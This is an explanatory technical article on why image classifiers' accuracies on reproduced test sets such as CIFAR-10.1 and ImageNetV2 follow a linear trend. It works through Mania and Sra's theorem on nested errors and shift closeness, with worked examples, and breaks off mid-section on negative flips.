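# Similar errors across image classifiers as an explanation of predictable accuracy under dataset shift

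## The accuracy trend on reproduced test sets

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "frog" or "truck". Researchers train a classifier by feeding it a large collection of labelled pictures and adjusting its parameters until its answers match the labels. They then run it on a *test set*, a separate collection of labelled pictures, and the fraction it labels correctly is its *accuracy*. This figure applies to other pictures only if they come from the same source as the test set. Often they don't, because cameras change or other people choose the pictures. Such a change is called a *distribution shift*. The source of the standard test set is the *original distribution*, P, and the source of a second test set is the *shifted distribution*, Q.

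Accuracy usually falls under a shift, but the fall is oddly regular. If we plot many classifiers' shifted accuracy against their original accuracy, the points lie close to a line for several well-studied pairs of test sets. This near-linear relationship is the *accuracy trend*. One explanation is that the classifiers make largely the same mistakes, so that a better model gets right nearly everything a worse one does, and some more. Researchers still disagree about how much of the trend this explains and how much is due to the shift.

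### Rebuilding CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

The trend came out of an experiment with another purpose. By 2018, researchers had spent about a decade tuning models against the same few test sets, which raised the worry that reported accuracies reflected the tuning more than general ability. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018) checked this in *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* by making a new test set in the same way as the old one. A year later, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) extended the work to the larger ImageNet benchmark in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*

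CIFAR-10 consists of colour pictures, 32 pixels by 32, in ten classes, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Its makers drew them from Tiny Images, which holds 80 million pictures filed under about 75,000 keywords, and left many of its pictures unused. Recht and colleagues traced every CIFAR-10 picture back to its keyword and took the 25 most common keywords in each class. One researcher picked about 9,000 new candidates from the same keywords, following the original instructions to labellers, and a second removed the unclear ones. They then sampled about 2,000 pictures in the original keyword proportions and removed near-duplicates. They ran no classifier on the pictures until the new set, known as CIFAR-10.1, was complete.

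ImageNet has 1,000 classes and full-size photographs. Its validation set, on which most papers report accuracy, comes almost entirely from the photo site Flickr. For the new version, ImageNetV2, the team collected 208,145 candidates from Flickr, mostly from the year after the original collection ended. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk saw grids of 48 pictures and selected those that showed the target class. Each grid also contained a few original ImageNet pictures, so the team could measure how often workers selected the old pictures (their *selection frequency*) and choose new ones to match in each class. The average selection frequency was 0.73 in the new set of 10,000 pictures and 0.71 in the old.

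Every model did worse on the new sets. The drops ran from 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and from 11 to 14 on ImageNet. Yet the order of the models hardly changed, and two simple formulas summarise the results:

$$\text{CIFAR-10: } \mathrm{acc}_{\text{new}} = 1.69\,\mathrm{acc}_{\text{orig}} - 72.7 \qquad \text{ImageNet: } \mathrm{acc}_{\text{new}} = 1.11\,\mathrm{acc}_{\text{orig}} - 20.2$$

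The table compares a few of the accuracies that Recht and colleagues measured with the values these formulas give. All figures are in percent, and the last column is simple arithmetic.

| Model | Test set | Original | New | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyramidNet with AutoAugment | CIFAR-10 | 98.4 | 95.5 | 93.6 |
| ResNet, 110 layers | CIFAR-10 | 93.5 | 85.2 | 85.3 |
| Random features, smallest version | CIFAR-10 | 83.3 | 67.9 | 68.1 |
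| PNASNet, large | ImageNet | 82.9 | 72.2 | 71.8 |
| ResNet, 152 layers | ImageNet | 78.3 | 67.0 | 66.7 |
| AlexNet | ImageNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 42.5 |
| Fisher vectors | ImageNet | 35.1 | 24.1 | 18.8 |

Both slopes are above 1, so each point gained on the old test set came with a gain of more than one point on the new one. Over-tuning would produce the opposite pattern. If later models scored higher because of years of fitting to the old test set, their advantage should have shrunk on new images.

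Chance is too small an effect to explain the drop in accuracy, since a test set of this size measures accuracy to within about one point. Near-duplicates of training pictures in the old CIFAR-10 test set explain at most another point. Recht and colleagues attribute the drop to small differences in how people chose the pictures, and they showed on ImageNet how much these differences matter. When they took only the pictures that workers selected most often, average accuracy was 2.1 points higher than on the original test set, but when they required only a selection frequency of at least 0.7, it was 3.2 points lower. The models' accuracies also stayed close to a line on both of these variants.

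This shift is subtle. A network trained to tell old CIFAR-10 test pictures from new ones was right 53.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Nine graduate students who labelled the hardest pictures from both sets did about equally well on each, but this result is preliminary because there were so few people.

### How straight the line is

The last row shows Fisher vectors, a method from before deep learning, whose accuracy differs from the ImageNet formula's prediction by more than five points. The formula was derived from the neural networks alone. A straight line in plain percentages also cannot hold over a wide range, because accuracy stops at 0 and 100. The usual remedy is the *probit scale*, which replaces an accuracy $\alpha$ with $\Phi^{-1}(\alpha)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84%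 becomes about 1 and 97.7% about 2, so the increase from 84% to 97.7% takes up about as much of the axis as the increase from 50% to 84%. Recht and colleagues found that one line on this scale fits both the networks and the Fisher vectors.

Later and larger *testbeds*, which are collections of models all evaluated on the same test sets, showed the same trend. The usual measure of fit is $R^2$, the share of the variation in shifted accuracy that the line accounts for, with 1 as a perfect fit. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) reports an $R^2$ of 0.995 for 1,060 models on CIFAR-10.1 and 0.996 for 219 models on ImageNetV2, both on probit axes. The CIFAR-10 models include old methods such as nearest neighbours, which labels a picture by looking up the most similar training pictures. Any explanation based on shared mistakes therefore has to cover methods that work very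 differently internally.

The line also changed how researchers measure robustness. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, give the example of one model that falls from 80% to 75% under a shift and another that falls from 90% to 76%. The second is still ahead on the shifted test set, but only because it started so much higher. To separate the two things, they let $\beta(x)$ be the shifted accuracy that the trend predicts for a model with original accuracy $x$, and define *effective robustness* as

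$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_Q(f) - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_P(f)).$$

For a model with 80% accuracy on the original ImageNet test set, the plain formula above predicts 68.6% on ImageNetV2. An actual score of 71% would mean an effective robustness of 2.4 points, while a score of 68.6% would mean zero, however good the model is otherwise.

Hardly any model of that time did much better on the reproduced test sets than the trend predicted. Among the 204 ImageNet models that Taori and colleagues tested, the main outliers at high accuracy had trained on far more data than the rest. Their listed gains over the trend range from 1.1 to 2.1 percentage points, compared with an accuracy drop of more than ten points. Most methods designed to improve robustness did not help on natural shifts of this kind. The best-known later exception is CLIP, a model trained on images paired with text. *Data Determines Distributional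 Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) cites much smaller accuracy drops for it on many shifts.

### Why there should be a line at all

A model's accuracy doesn't show which pictures it gets wrong. Suppose a tenth of the original pictures are dark and another tenth are cluttered. One model fails on exactly the dark ones and another on exactly the cluttered ones, so both score 90%. If a new test set has 20% dark pictures and 5% cluttered ones, the first model drops to 80% and the second rises to 95%. A shift toward cluttered pictures would have favored the first model instead. We couldn't have predicted which model would do better from their original accuracies, and with a few hundred models like these, a plot of new accuracy against original accuracy would show widely scattered points rather than a clear trend.

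Theory doesn't predict the line either. As Miller and colleagues point out, the classical guarantees have the form $|\mathrm{acc}_P(f) - \mathrm{acc}_Q(f)| \le d(P,Q)$, where $d$ is some distance between the two distributions. Such a bound allows the points to lie anywhere in a band around the diagonal, but the measured points lie close to a line well below the diagonal.

The regularity could come from the models. If they all fail on the same pictures, none of them specialises in dark or cluttered pictures, so a shift towards one kind of picture wouldn't favour some models over others. The regularity could also come from the shift, if it changes all kinds of picture in a similar way and so gives no model an advantage.

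Recht and colleagues offered two small mathematical models that attribute the trend to the shift. In the 2018 paper's model, pictures are either easy or hard, and every classifier's error rate on the hard ones is $\kappa$ times its error rate on the easy ones. A shift that changes only the proportions of easy and hard pictures then multiplies every classifier's total error by the same factor, so the classifiers' accuracies on the two test sets fall on a line. Recht and colleagues meant this model only as an illustration, and it is too simple to be quantitatively accurate. Between the two CIFAR-10 test sets, the error of the weakest random-features model grew by a factor of 1.9, and that of the best network by 2.8.

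The 2019 version is more flexible. Each picture has a difficulty $\tau$, each classifier a skill $s$, and the classifier is right with probability $\Phi(s-\tau)$. If the difficulties in a test set follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the accuracy works out as

$$\alpha = \Phi\!\left(\frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}\right).$$

The probit transformation removes the outer $\Phi$, leaving a linear function of $s$. A second test set, with its own mean and variance, gives another linear function of the same $s$. The second probit accuracy is therefore a linear function of the first, with slope $\sqrt{\sigma_1^2+1}\,/\sqrt{\sigma_2^2+1}$.

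Both explanations depend on more than the shift, because they assume that all classifiers find the same pictures hard. If each classifier had its own ranking of difficulty, the same change in the pictures would affect each one's accuracy differently, and there would be no reason to expect the points to fall on a line. The skill-and-difficulty model needs only a fairly weak form of this assumption. Given a picture's difficulty, whether each classifier gets it right is still a matter of chance, so a weak classifier will sometimes succeed where a strong one fails.

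### The explanation from shared mistakes

The similarity explanation makes the stronger assumption. Recht and colleagues noted in 2019 that their CIFAR-10 networks shared many errors. In *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*, Mania and Sra (2020) formalized this idea by proving that if better models get right almost everything that worse ones do, and the shift is not too large in a particular sense, the accuracies must lie near a line.

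Suppose there are ten images, each representing a kind of picture that makes up a tenth of the original distribution. Model A gets images 1 to 5 right, model B gets 1 to 7 right, and model C gets 1 to 9 right. The models are *ordered*, meaning that each gets right every image the weaker ones do. A *slice* is the set of images that one model gets right and the next weaker model gets wrong, so images 6 and 7 form one slice and images 8 and 9 form another.

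In a hypothetical shift, images 1 to 5 shrink from 50% to 40% of the total, the first slice grows from 20% to 22%, the second shrinks from 20% to 18%, and image 10, which all three models misclassify, doubles to 20%. Model A then scores 40%, B 62% and C 80%. A line through A and C would put B at 60%, so B's *residual*, its vertical distance from the line, is 2 points.

A model D could also score 70% on the original distribution by classifying images 1 to 3 and 7 to 10 correctly. Under the same shift it scores 73%, which is 13 points above the line, because image 10 gains weight and D is the only model that classifies it correctly. B's lead over A equals the weight of the first slice, and B can leave the line only if the weights of the two slices change by different proportions.

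Models with similar errors can still depart from the trend. If the first slice grows to 38% of the pictures and the second shrinks to 2%, with the rest unchanged, the models are ordered as neatly as before, but B scores 78%, almost level with C and 18 points above the line. Shared mistakes limit the ways a shift can break the trend, but they don't rule out this one. The similarity explanation therefore always depends partly on the shift, though how much is disputed.

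The obvious measurement is how often a weaker model is right where a stronger one is wrong. Any measure of shared mistakes has to account for accuracy, which raw agreement does not. Two models with 95% accuracy and unrelated mistakes would still both be right or both be wrong on 90.5% of pictures. Researchers can then look for the source of the overlap by changing the training data or the design of the network. A harder test is whether models that fall off the trend line fail on different pictures, as they should if shared mistakes keep the others on it.

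Miller and colleagues tested the same CIFAR-10-trained models on different test sets. The models' accuracies stay close to a line on CIFAR-10.1 and on images with artificial fog, but follow it much less well on images with Gaussian noise. Since the models are the same, the difference has to come from the shift.

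## What follows mathematically from nested errors

If a better model correctly classifies every picture that a worse one does, its lead comes entirely from pictures that the worse one misses. Mania and Sra (2020, revised 2021) built their argument on this fact. If the nesting also holds on the new test set, that alone ensures that the models keep their ranking there. For their accuracies to fall near a line as well, the shift must meet a further condition.

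### Dominance probability

Let A and B be two models, with B the more accurate on the original distribution P. We'll write $\alpha_A$ and $\alpha_B$ for their original accuracies and $\alpha'_A$ and $\alpha'_B$ for their accuracies on the shifted distribution Q. The *dominance probability* of the pair is the chance that the worse model beats the better one on a picture:

$$D = P(\text{A right, B wrong}).$$

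Ordered models have $D=0$ for every pair. Real classifiers never satisfy this exactly, so Mania and Sra assume only that every pair has $D \le \zeta$ for some small $\zeta$.

Dominance is closely tied to *model similarity*, the probability that two models are both right or both wrong. B is right where A is wrong with probability $D + (\alpha_B - \alpha_A)$, since B has to make up for the pictures it loses to A and still come out ahead by the full gap. Adding the two kinds of disagreement and subtracting from 1 gives

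$$\text{similarity} = 1 - (\alpha_B - \alpha_A) - 2D.$$

For accuracies of 0.6 and 0.8, ordered models have a similarity of 0.8, the highest possible. If their errors were independent, $D$ would be $0.6 \times 0.2 = 0.12$ and the similarity would be 0.56. A pair with $D = 0.08$ is more alike than chance would produce but still far from ordered, so the argument relies on a stronger property than greater-than-chance similarity.

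When both models are very accurate, a small dominance probability is also weaker evidence that they make similar mistakes. $D$ can't exceed the better model's error rate, so if B is right 97% of the time, $D$ is at most 0.03 however different the two models' mistakes are.

### Why the ranking survives

Pictures that both models get right add the same amount to both accuracies. The difference in shifted accuracy therefore depends only on the pictures where exactly one of them is right:

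$$\alpha'_B - \alpha'_A = Q(\text{B right, A wrong}) - Q(\text{A right, B wrong}).$$

This is true of any two models and any distribution. If B also gets right everything that A gets right under Q, the last term is zero and B is at least as accurate as A. This holds however large the shift is, whether Q consists of pencil drawings or photographs taken at night. The two models tie if Q contains no pictures that B gets right and A gets wrong.

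The models' errors don't need to be perfectly nested for the ranking to hold. If only model A is right on 4% of the shifted images and only model B is right on 9%, B is still five percentage points more accurate. The ranking changes only if A's share exceeds B's.

But the nesting has to hold under Q, and a dominance probability measured on the original test set doesn't guarantee that. A shift could introduce a kind of picture that is very rare under P and that only weaker models classify correctly. In *Deconstructing Distributions*, Kaplun, Ghosh and colleagues (2022) built a real test set of 1,000 pictures, CIFAR-10-Neg, on which models trained on CIFAR-10 tend to be less accurate the more accurate they are on CIFAR-10 itself.

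A preserved ranking means the relationship between the two accuracies is *monotonic*, so as one goes up, the other doesn't go down. This is enough to choose the best model from a list by its original accuracy, but we also need the shape of the curve relating the two accuracies to predict what that model will score on the new test set.

In *Monotonic Risk Relationships under Distribution Shifts for Regularized Risk Minimization*, LeJeune, Liu and Heckel (2024) distinguish monotonic from linear relationships between errors in a setting simple enough for exact results. They study linear models, which predict from a weighted sum of the input's features, in the limit of many features and training examples. For a certain class of shifts, the models' errors on the two distributions rise and fall together as the training settings vary. The relationship is exactly linear for squared error, the usual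 measure when a model predicts a number. For classification error, they prove in general only that the relationship is monotonic, although for some shifts it becomes linear after a suitable transformation of the errors.

### The slope is a ratio of weights

Now let the models be ordered under both P and Q, and let A and B be neighbours in the ranking. B's lead is the weight of the slice between them, so the slope from A's point to B's point on the plot is

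$$\frac{\alpha'_B - \alpha'_A}{\alpha_B - \alpha_A} = \frac{Q(\text{slice})}{P(\text{slice})}.$$

A slope of 1.2 between two neighbouring classifiers means that the pictures only the more accurate one gets right are 1.2 times as common in the new test set as in the old. All the points lie on one line only if this ratio is the same for every pair of neighbours.

Nothing about the models makes these ratios equal. The slices can have any non-negative weights under Q that add up to at most 1, so the shifted accuracies of a set of ordered models can be any list that never decreases. The points could form a staircase, or stay flat for a long way and then rise steeply. If they lie on a straight line, that has to come from the shift.

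The ratios can be estimated roughly from the accuracies that Recht and colleagues measured on the rebuilt test sets. Each ratio in the table below is the gain in accuracy on the new test set divided by the gain on the old one, both in percentage points. It equals the ratio of the slice's weights only if the two models are ordered on both test sets.

| Step from the weaker to the stronger model | Original gain | New gain | Ratio |
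|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10: smallest random-features model to 110-layer ResNet | 10.2 | 17.3 | 1.70 |
| CIFAR-10: 110-layer ResNet to PyramidNet | 4.9 | 10.3 | 2.10 |
| ImageNet: Fisher vectors to AlexNet | 21.4 | 19.9 | 0.93 |
| ImageNet: AlexNet to 152-layer ResNet | 21.8 | 23.0 | 1.06 |
| ImageNet: 152-layer ResNet to PNASNet | 4.6 | 5.2 | 1.13 |

The ratios rise with accuracy on both benchmarks, which suggests that the images only the best models get right gained the most weight. The trend therefore bends slightly upwards on linear axes.

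This bend is what the probit scale removes, and we can work out which ratios it requires. Take a line of slope 1 on probit axes, $\Phi^{-1}(\alpha') = \Phi^{-1}(\alpha) + v$, and write $z$ for $\Phi^{-1}(\alpha)$. For a very thin slice at original accuracy $\alpha$, the ratio of weights has to be

$$\frac{d\alpha'}{d\alpha} = e^{-vz - v^2/2}.$$

With $v=-0.5$ this is 0.88 at an original accuracy of 50%, 1.45 at 84% and 2.40 at 97.7%. A line on probit axes therefore requires a specific pattern of shift, just as a line on plain axes does, but here the weight must move steadily towards the harder slices.

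### When a shift counts as small

To get a line out of the argument, Mania and Sra need to limit how unevenly a shift can treat the slices. They do this with a condition called *closeness*, which looks at three models at a time. Each of the three is right or wrong on any given picture, so there are eight possible outcomes. Closeness concerns six of them and leaves out the two in which all three models are right or all three are wrong. P and Q are $(\delta_1,\delta_2,\nu_1,\nu_2)$-close if every such event $E$, for every choice of three models, satisfies

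$$(1-\delta_1)P(E) - \nu_1 \;\le\; Q(E) \;\le\; (1+\delta_2)P(E) + \nu_2.$$

The two $\delta$s limit the proportional change in an event's probability, while the $\nu$s are small fixed allowances that matter mostly for rare events. Mania and Sra estimated the values (0.31, 0.38, 0.005, 0.008) for ImageNet and ImageNetV2. With these values, an event that covers 10% of the original pictures must cover between 6.4% and 14.6% of the shifted ones, and an event with zero probability under P can have a probability of up to 0.8% under Q.

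The two omitted outcomes don't affect how close the three points are to a line. Pictures that all three models get right add the same amount to each model's shifted accuracy, so if they become more common, the three points move up together. Pictures that all three get wrong add nothing to any model's accuracy. Q can therefore contain many more pictures that every model gets wrong than P does and still be close to P.

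This makes closeness much easier to satisfy than closeness under the usual distances between distributions. Total variation distance, for example, is the largest difference in probability over all possible events. If P and Q have no possible pictures in common, the total variation distance is 1, its maximum, even if every model does equally well on both. A collection of $h$ models has only $6\binom{h}{3}$ events to check, and researchers can estimate the probability of each by counting pictures in the two test sets. Inequalities of the same form appear in differential privacy, where they compare an algorithm's outputs on two databases.

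The condition holds for any two distributions when, for example, $\delta_1$ and $\nu_2$ are both 1, so it is useful only when the parameters are small. Closeness depends on the collection of models as well as on P and Q, so two test sets can be close for one collection but not after we add another model to it.

In one respect, closeness is a stricter condition than a line requires. If a shift multiplied the weight of every slice by exactly 1.7, ordered models would lie on a perfect line with a slope of 1.7. Yet closeness would need a $\delta_2$ of about 0.7, because it compares each probability with its old value and not with the average change. How well the models fit a line depends on how much the ratios differ from each other.

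Closeness also limits how much the ranking can change when we know only that the models are ordered under P. With the values above, the slice between A and B still has a weight of at least $0.69(\alpha_B-\alpha_A) - 0.005$ after the shift. A can be right where B is wrong on at most 1.6% of the shifted pictures, because the third model in the triple splits this event into two parts, each covering at most 0.8% of the pictures. B must therefore stay ahead if its original lead is more than about three percentage points.

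### The bound for three models

Let C be a third model, more accurate than B, and let all three be ordered under P. We draw a line from A's point to C's point and ask how large B's residual can be. Let

$$b = \alpha_B - \alpha_A, \qquad c = \alpha_C - \alpha_B, \qquad t = \frac{b}{b+c}.$$

The two slices have original weights $b$ and $c$, and B is a fraction $t$ of the way from A to C along the horizontal axis. We write $q_{BC}$ for the probability under Q that B and C are right and A is wrong, $q_C$ for the probability that C alone is right, and so on.

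The height of the line at B is $\alpha'_A + t(\alpha'_C - \alpha'_A)$. If we write each shifted accuracy as a sum of these probabilities and subtract $\alpha'_B$, the probability that all three are right cancels, leaving

$$r = \underbrace{t\,q_C - (1-t)\,q_{BC}}_{\text{the two slices}} \;+\; \underbrace{(1-t)\,q_A + q_{AC} - t\,q_{AB} - q_B}_{\text{events that break the order}}.$$

A positive $r$ means that B is below the line. The first part is easier to read after some rearranging:

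$$t\,q_C - (1-t)\,q_{BC} = \frac{bc}{b+c}\left(\frac{q_C}{c} - \frac{q_{BC}}{b}\right).$$

The fractions in the brackets are the two slice ratios. If the models stay ordered under Q, the remaining terms are zero, and B's residual equals $bc/(b+c)$ times the difference between the two ratios. In the earlier ten-image example, the two slices were 20% each and had ratios of 1.1 and 0.9, so the formula gives $0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.02$, the same two-point residual as before.

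Closeness limits how far apart the ratios can be. One slice can grow by a proportion of at most $\delta_2$ while the other shrinks by at most $\delta_1$, so apart from the small allowances the ratios differ by no more than $\delta_1+\delta_2$. Let $\nu$ be the larger of $\nu_1$ and $\nu_2$. The allowances on the two slices add at most $\nu$ to the residual. The events that break the order have probability zero under P and at most $\nu$ each under Q, and they add at most $(2-t)\nu$ in one direction or $(1+t)\nu$ in the other. All of these small terms together never exceed $3\nu$, which gives Mania and Sra's Proposition 1:

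$$|r| \;\le\; \frac{(\alpha_B-\alpha_A)(\alpha_C-\alpha_B)}{\alpha_C-\alpha_A}\,(\delta_1+\delta_2) + 3\nu.$$

If models A, B and C have accuracies of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, and the parameters have their ImageNet values, the fraction is 0.05 and the first term is $0.05 \times 0.69 = 0.0345$. B is halfway between A and C, so the small terms add up to $2.5\nu$, or 0.020. The residual is therefore at most 0.055, or 5.5 percentage points.

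We can halve this by choosing a better line. The line from A to C puts the whole error on B. If we shift it halfway towards B, all three points are the same distance from it, and no residual is greater than about 2.7 points.

The ranking alone gives a weaker bound. If the shifted accuracies of A and C are 20 points apart and B's is somewhere between them, B can be at most 10 points from the line joining A and C, because the line at B is halfway between their shifted accuracies. Closeness lowers this limit to 5.5 points, which is still far looser than the fit researchers see in practice.

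The first term is largest when B is halfway between the other two. It shrinks to zero as B approaches either of them, because a slice with almost no weight can't move a point far, however much its ratio changes.

### More than three models

A testbed has dozens or hundreds of models, and they all have to be near the same line. Mania and Sra's Corollary 1 extends the result to any number of ordered models. If the original accuracies of the weakest and the strongest model differ by $L$, there is a line from which every residual is at most

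$$\frac{25}{64}\,L\,\frac{\delta_1+\delta_2}{2} + 3\nu.$$

Mania and Sra start the proof with the line through the weakest and strongest models. They take the models farthest above and below this line and use Proposition 1 to bound both distances. A parallel line halfway between these two models is close to every point in the collection. The factor 25/64 comes from assuming the two farthest models are in the worst positions for the bound, and Mania and Sra note that a longer proof could improve this factor.

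The guarantee depends on the range of the models' accuracies but not on the number of models. Adding a thousand models between the weakest and the strongest leaves it unchanged, as long as all the models are ordered and P and Q remain close for the enlarged collection. With the ImageNet parameters, the guarantee is about 5 points for models that span 20 points of original accuracy, and about 9 points for models that span 50.

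The proof also doesn't need all of the closeness conditions. With four models numbered from weakest to strongest, we need only the conditions for the triples (1, 2, 4) and (1, 3, 4) to show that models 2 and 3 are both near the line between models 1 and 4. Violations that involve only (1, 2, 3) or (2, 3, 4) don't affect the result.

### What goes wrong without either condition

Mania and Sra's theorem needs both of its assumptions, and there is a simple counterexample for each.

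The first is an extreme version of the uneven shift in the ten-image example. Three perfectly ordered models again have original accuracies of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. Under Q, the slice between A and B grows from 10% of the pictures to 40%, the slice between B and C disappears, and the share that all three models get right falls from 60% to 50%. The shifted accuracies are then 0.5, 0.9 and 0.9. With slice ratios of 4 and 0, the formula puts B $0.05 \times 4 = 0.2$, or 20 points, above the line. This shift isn't close in the sense above, because under the ImageNet parameters the first slice could grow to at most 14.6%.

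In the other counterexample, the shift is close but the models are not similar. They have the same original accuracies as before, and each makes its errors independently of the others. For instance, the probability that only C is right is $0.4 \times 0.3 \times 0.8 = 0.096$. The table shows a shift that stays within the ImageNet limits for all six events.

| Models that are right | Original probability | Shifted probability | Allowed range |
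|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 0.036 | 0.050 | 0.020 to 0.058 |
| B only | 0.056 | 0.035 | 0.034 to 0.085 |
| C only | 0.096 | 0.140 | 0.061 to 0.140 |
| A and B | 0.084 | 0.054 | 0.053 to 0.124 |
| A and C | 0.144 | 0.205 | 0.094 to 0.207 |
| B and C | 0.224 | 0.150 | 0.150 to 0.317 |

If the probability that all three are right rises from 0.336 to 0.340, the shifted accuracies are 0.649 for A, 0.579 for B and 0.835 for C. The line through A and C predicts 0.742 for B, so B falls 0.163 below it. B is also now less accurate than A, so the ranking changes too.

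This shift favours pictures that B gets wrong and the other two get right. With independent errors, these make up about 14% of the original distribution. With ordered models there are none, because if B gets a picture wrong and C gets it right, A must get it wrong too. A shift therefore has fewer combinations of right and wrong answers to favour.

### Models that are nearly ordered

Actual classifiers are somewhere between these extremes, so the useful question is how quickly the guarantee weakens as $\zeta$ grows. When B is halfway between A and C, the residual is

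$$r = \left(\tfrac12 q_A + \tfrac12 q_C + q_{AC}\right) - \left(\tfrac12 q_{AB} + \tfrac12 q_{BC} + q_B\right).$$

The events in the first bracket push B below the line and those in the second push it above. If we replace Q with P, the two brackets are equal, because plotting each accuracy against itself puts all three points on the diagonal. Call this common value $S$. Closeness lets one bracket grow by $\delta_2 S$ and the other shrink by $\delta_1 S$, apart from the small allowances, and therefore

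$$|r| \;\le\; (\delta_1+\delta_2)\,S + 2(\nu_1+\nu_2).$$

Similarity affects this bound only through $S$. For accuracies of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, $S$ is 0.05 if the models are ordered and 0.21 if their errors are independent. If every dominance probability is at most $\zeta$, $S$ is at most $0.05+\zeta$. With the ImageNet parameters, each percentage point added to $\zeta$ therefore raises the largest possible residual by about 0.7 points.

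Mania and Sra estimated the worst case for $\zeta = 0.05$ with a computer search over a grid of possible probabilities. They report a largest residual of 0.084, or 0.042 after moving the line. This appears slightly too low, because the formula gives $0.69 \times 0.10 + 0.026 = 0.095$ and a shift can reach that value. One example starts with original probabilities of 0.10 for C alone, 0.05 for A and C, 0.11 for B and C, 0.04 for B alone, 0.01 for A and B and zero for A alone, and then moves each to the limit that closeness allows. With smaller parameters of (0, 0.25, 0.005, 0.005), the search and the formula both give 0.045, or 0.0225 after moving the line.

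The correction is small and doesn't change the conclusion. A little dominance weakens the guarantee, but the bound for nearly ordered models is still well below the 0.171 that the formula gives for independent errors.

### The claim in its correct form

Short versions of the theorem often include its assumption about the models but leave out its condition on the shift. LeJeune and colleagues say the relationship is approximately linear if accurate models get right most of the examples that less accurate ones get right. Baek, Raghunathan and Kolter (2025), in *Theory of Agreement-on-the-Line in Linear Models and Gaussian Data*, likewise describe an assumption about which examples weaker and stronger models get right. Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021), in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, include the condition on the shift, saying that the accuracies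 must be nearly collinear unless the shift is large in a certain sense.

The theorem needs that qualification because similar models do not always give a line. The models with shifted accuracies of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.9 do not, although they are as similar as their original accuracies allow. Models that are ordered on both distributions keep their ranking under any shift, and they lie near a line when the shift changes the weights of their slices by similar proportions. If the models are only nearly ordered on the original distribution, closeness still limits how far they can be from a line.

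If a model is so far from the line that its residual exceeds the theorem's bound, either the model isn't similar enough to the others or the shift isn't close for that collection of models. To determine which, we would have to look at the individual images, as Andreassen and colleagues did when they found that their off-trend models break the similarity assumption.

A good linear fit doesn't prove that the models are similar. Baek and colleagues note that in the simplest Gaussian data models, where a shift only rescales the class averages or the spread of the data, any set of linear classifiers will have accuracies that fall exactly on a probit line, whatever mistakes the classifiers share. Mania and Sra left open whether real classifiers ever follow a line while violating their conditions.

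## Do the ImageNet and CIFAR-10 models meet the conditions?

To check Mania and Sra's two conditions, we can run every model on both test sets, record which pictures each one gets right, and count how often one model is right where another is wrong. On ImageNet, a weaker model is seldom right where a stronger one is wrong, although real models are some way from a strict ordering, in which a stronger model gets right every picture that a weaker one does. The counts are harder to interpret as evidence for the other condition, closeness, because they come from the same evaluations as the line relating accuracy on the two test sets.

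### Agreement between pairs of models

*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) measured model similarity to explain why test sets stay useful after years of reuse. Each new model researchers try on a test set is another chance to get a high score by luck. But models that classify the same pictures correctly benefit from the same luck, so trying a similar model adds little to the risk of a misleadingly high score.

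The 66 ImageNet classifiers came from the testbed of Recht and colleagues and included AlexNet and several VGG, Inception, ResNet and DenseNet networks. The mean similarity over all 2,145 pairs of models was 0.85, compared with the 0.62 expected if the models had made their errors independently.

Similarity equals $1 - (\alpha_B - \alpha_A) - 2D$. The accuracy gap between two models is the same whether or not their errors are related, so the difference between the mean similarities of 0.85 and 0.62 comes entirely from $D$. The average dominance probability is therefore $(0.85-0.62)/2 = 0.115$ lower than it would be with independent errors. It is also at most $(1-0.85)/2 = 0.075$, since the accuracy gap can't be negative.

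Mania and colleagues also counted how many models got each picture right. All 66 were right on 27.8% of the pictures in the ImageNet validation set, at least 60 were right on 55.9%, and none were right on 4.7%, or about 2,350 pictures. If models made independent mistakes on everything except a set of easy pictures, there would be almost no pictures that all 66 missed, so the models' failures overlap as well as their successes.

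The same count shows how far the models are from being ordered. In an ordered testbed, the pictures that every model misses are exactly those that the best model misses. PNASNet, the best ImageNet network in the earlier table, misses 17.1%. So on about 12% of the pictures, PNASNet is wrong and at least one other model is right. Because there are 65 weaker models, each may be right on only a small share of these pictures.

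The study's CIFAR-10 evidence is narrower. Mania and colleagues trained 320 versions of a 110-layer ResNet with randomly chosen settings, such as the optimizer and the type of data augmentation. They saved ten copies of each during training and kept the 1,235 copies with at least 50% accuracy. These copies were much more similar than they would be if their errors were independent, but they all came from one family of networks, and many were the same network saved at different points in training.

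They also ran DARTS, a program that searches automatically for good network designs. Twenty randomly selected designs had a mean accuracy of 96.8% and a mean similarity of 97.5%, compared with about 93.8% if their errors were independent. The two similarities are close because the models are so accurate, but pairs of designs disagreed on an average of 2.5% of the pictures, less than half the 6.2% expected from independent errors.

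### How often the weaker model is right

Mania and Sra measured dominance directly in 2020, again on 66 ImageNet models. Every dominance probability was below 0.09, and 76% of them were below 0.05. They also became smaller as the accuracy gap grew. (The two sets of 66 can't be quite the same. Mania and Sra's accuracies start at 21%, and no collection with such a weak model could have 27.8% of the pictures right for every model.)

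These values are low for ImageNet. If two models with accuracies of 75% and 78% made independent errors, their dominance probability would be 0.165, nearly twice the largest that Mania and Sra found for any pair.

On CIFAR-10, the dominance probabilities of 30 models were all below 0.08, and most were 0.04 or lower. This is much weaker evidence, because models with accuracies of 93% and 96% would have a dominance probability of 0.037 even if their errors were independent.

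When engineers replace an old classifier with a new one, they measure the share of all pictures that are *negative flips*, meaning the old classifier got them right and the new one gets them wrong. If the new classifier is more accurate, this share is the dominance probability. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) measured it on ImageNet in *Positive-Congruent Training*, for networks designed between 2012 and 2017. They also divided it by the rate for independent errors, $\alpha_A(1-\alpha_B)$, to compare pairs with different accuracies.

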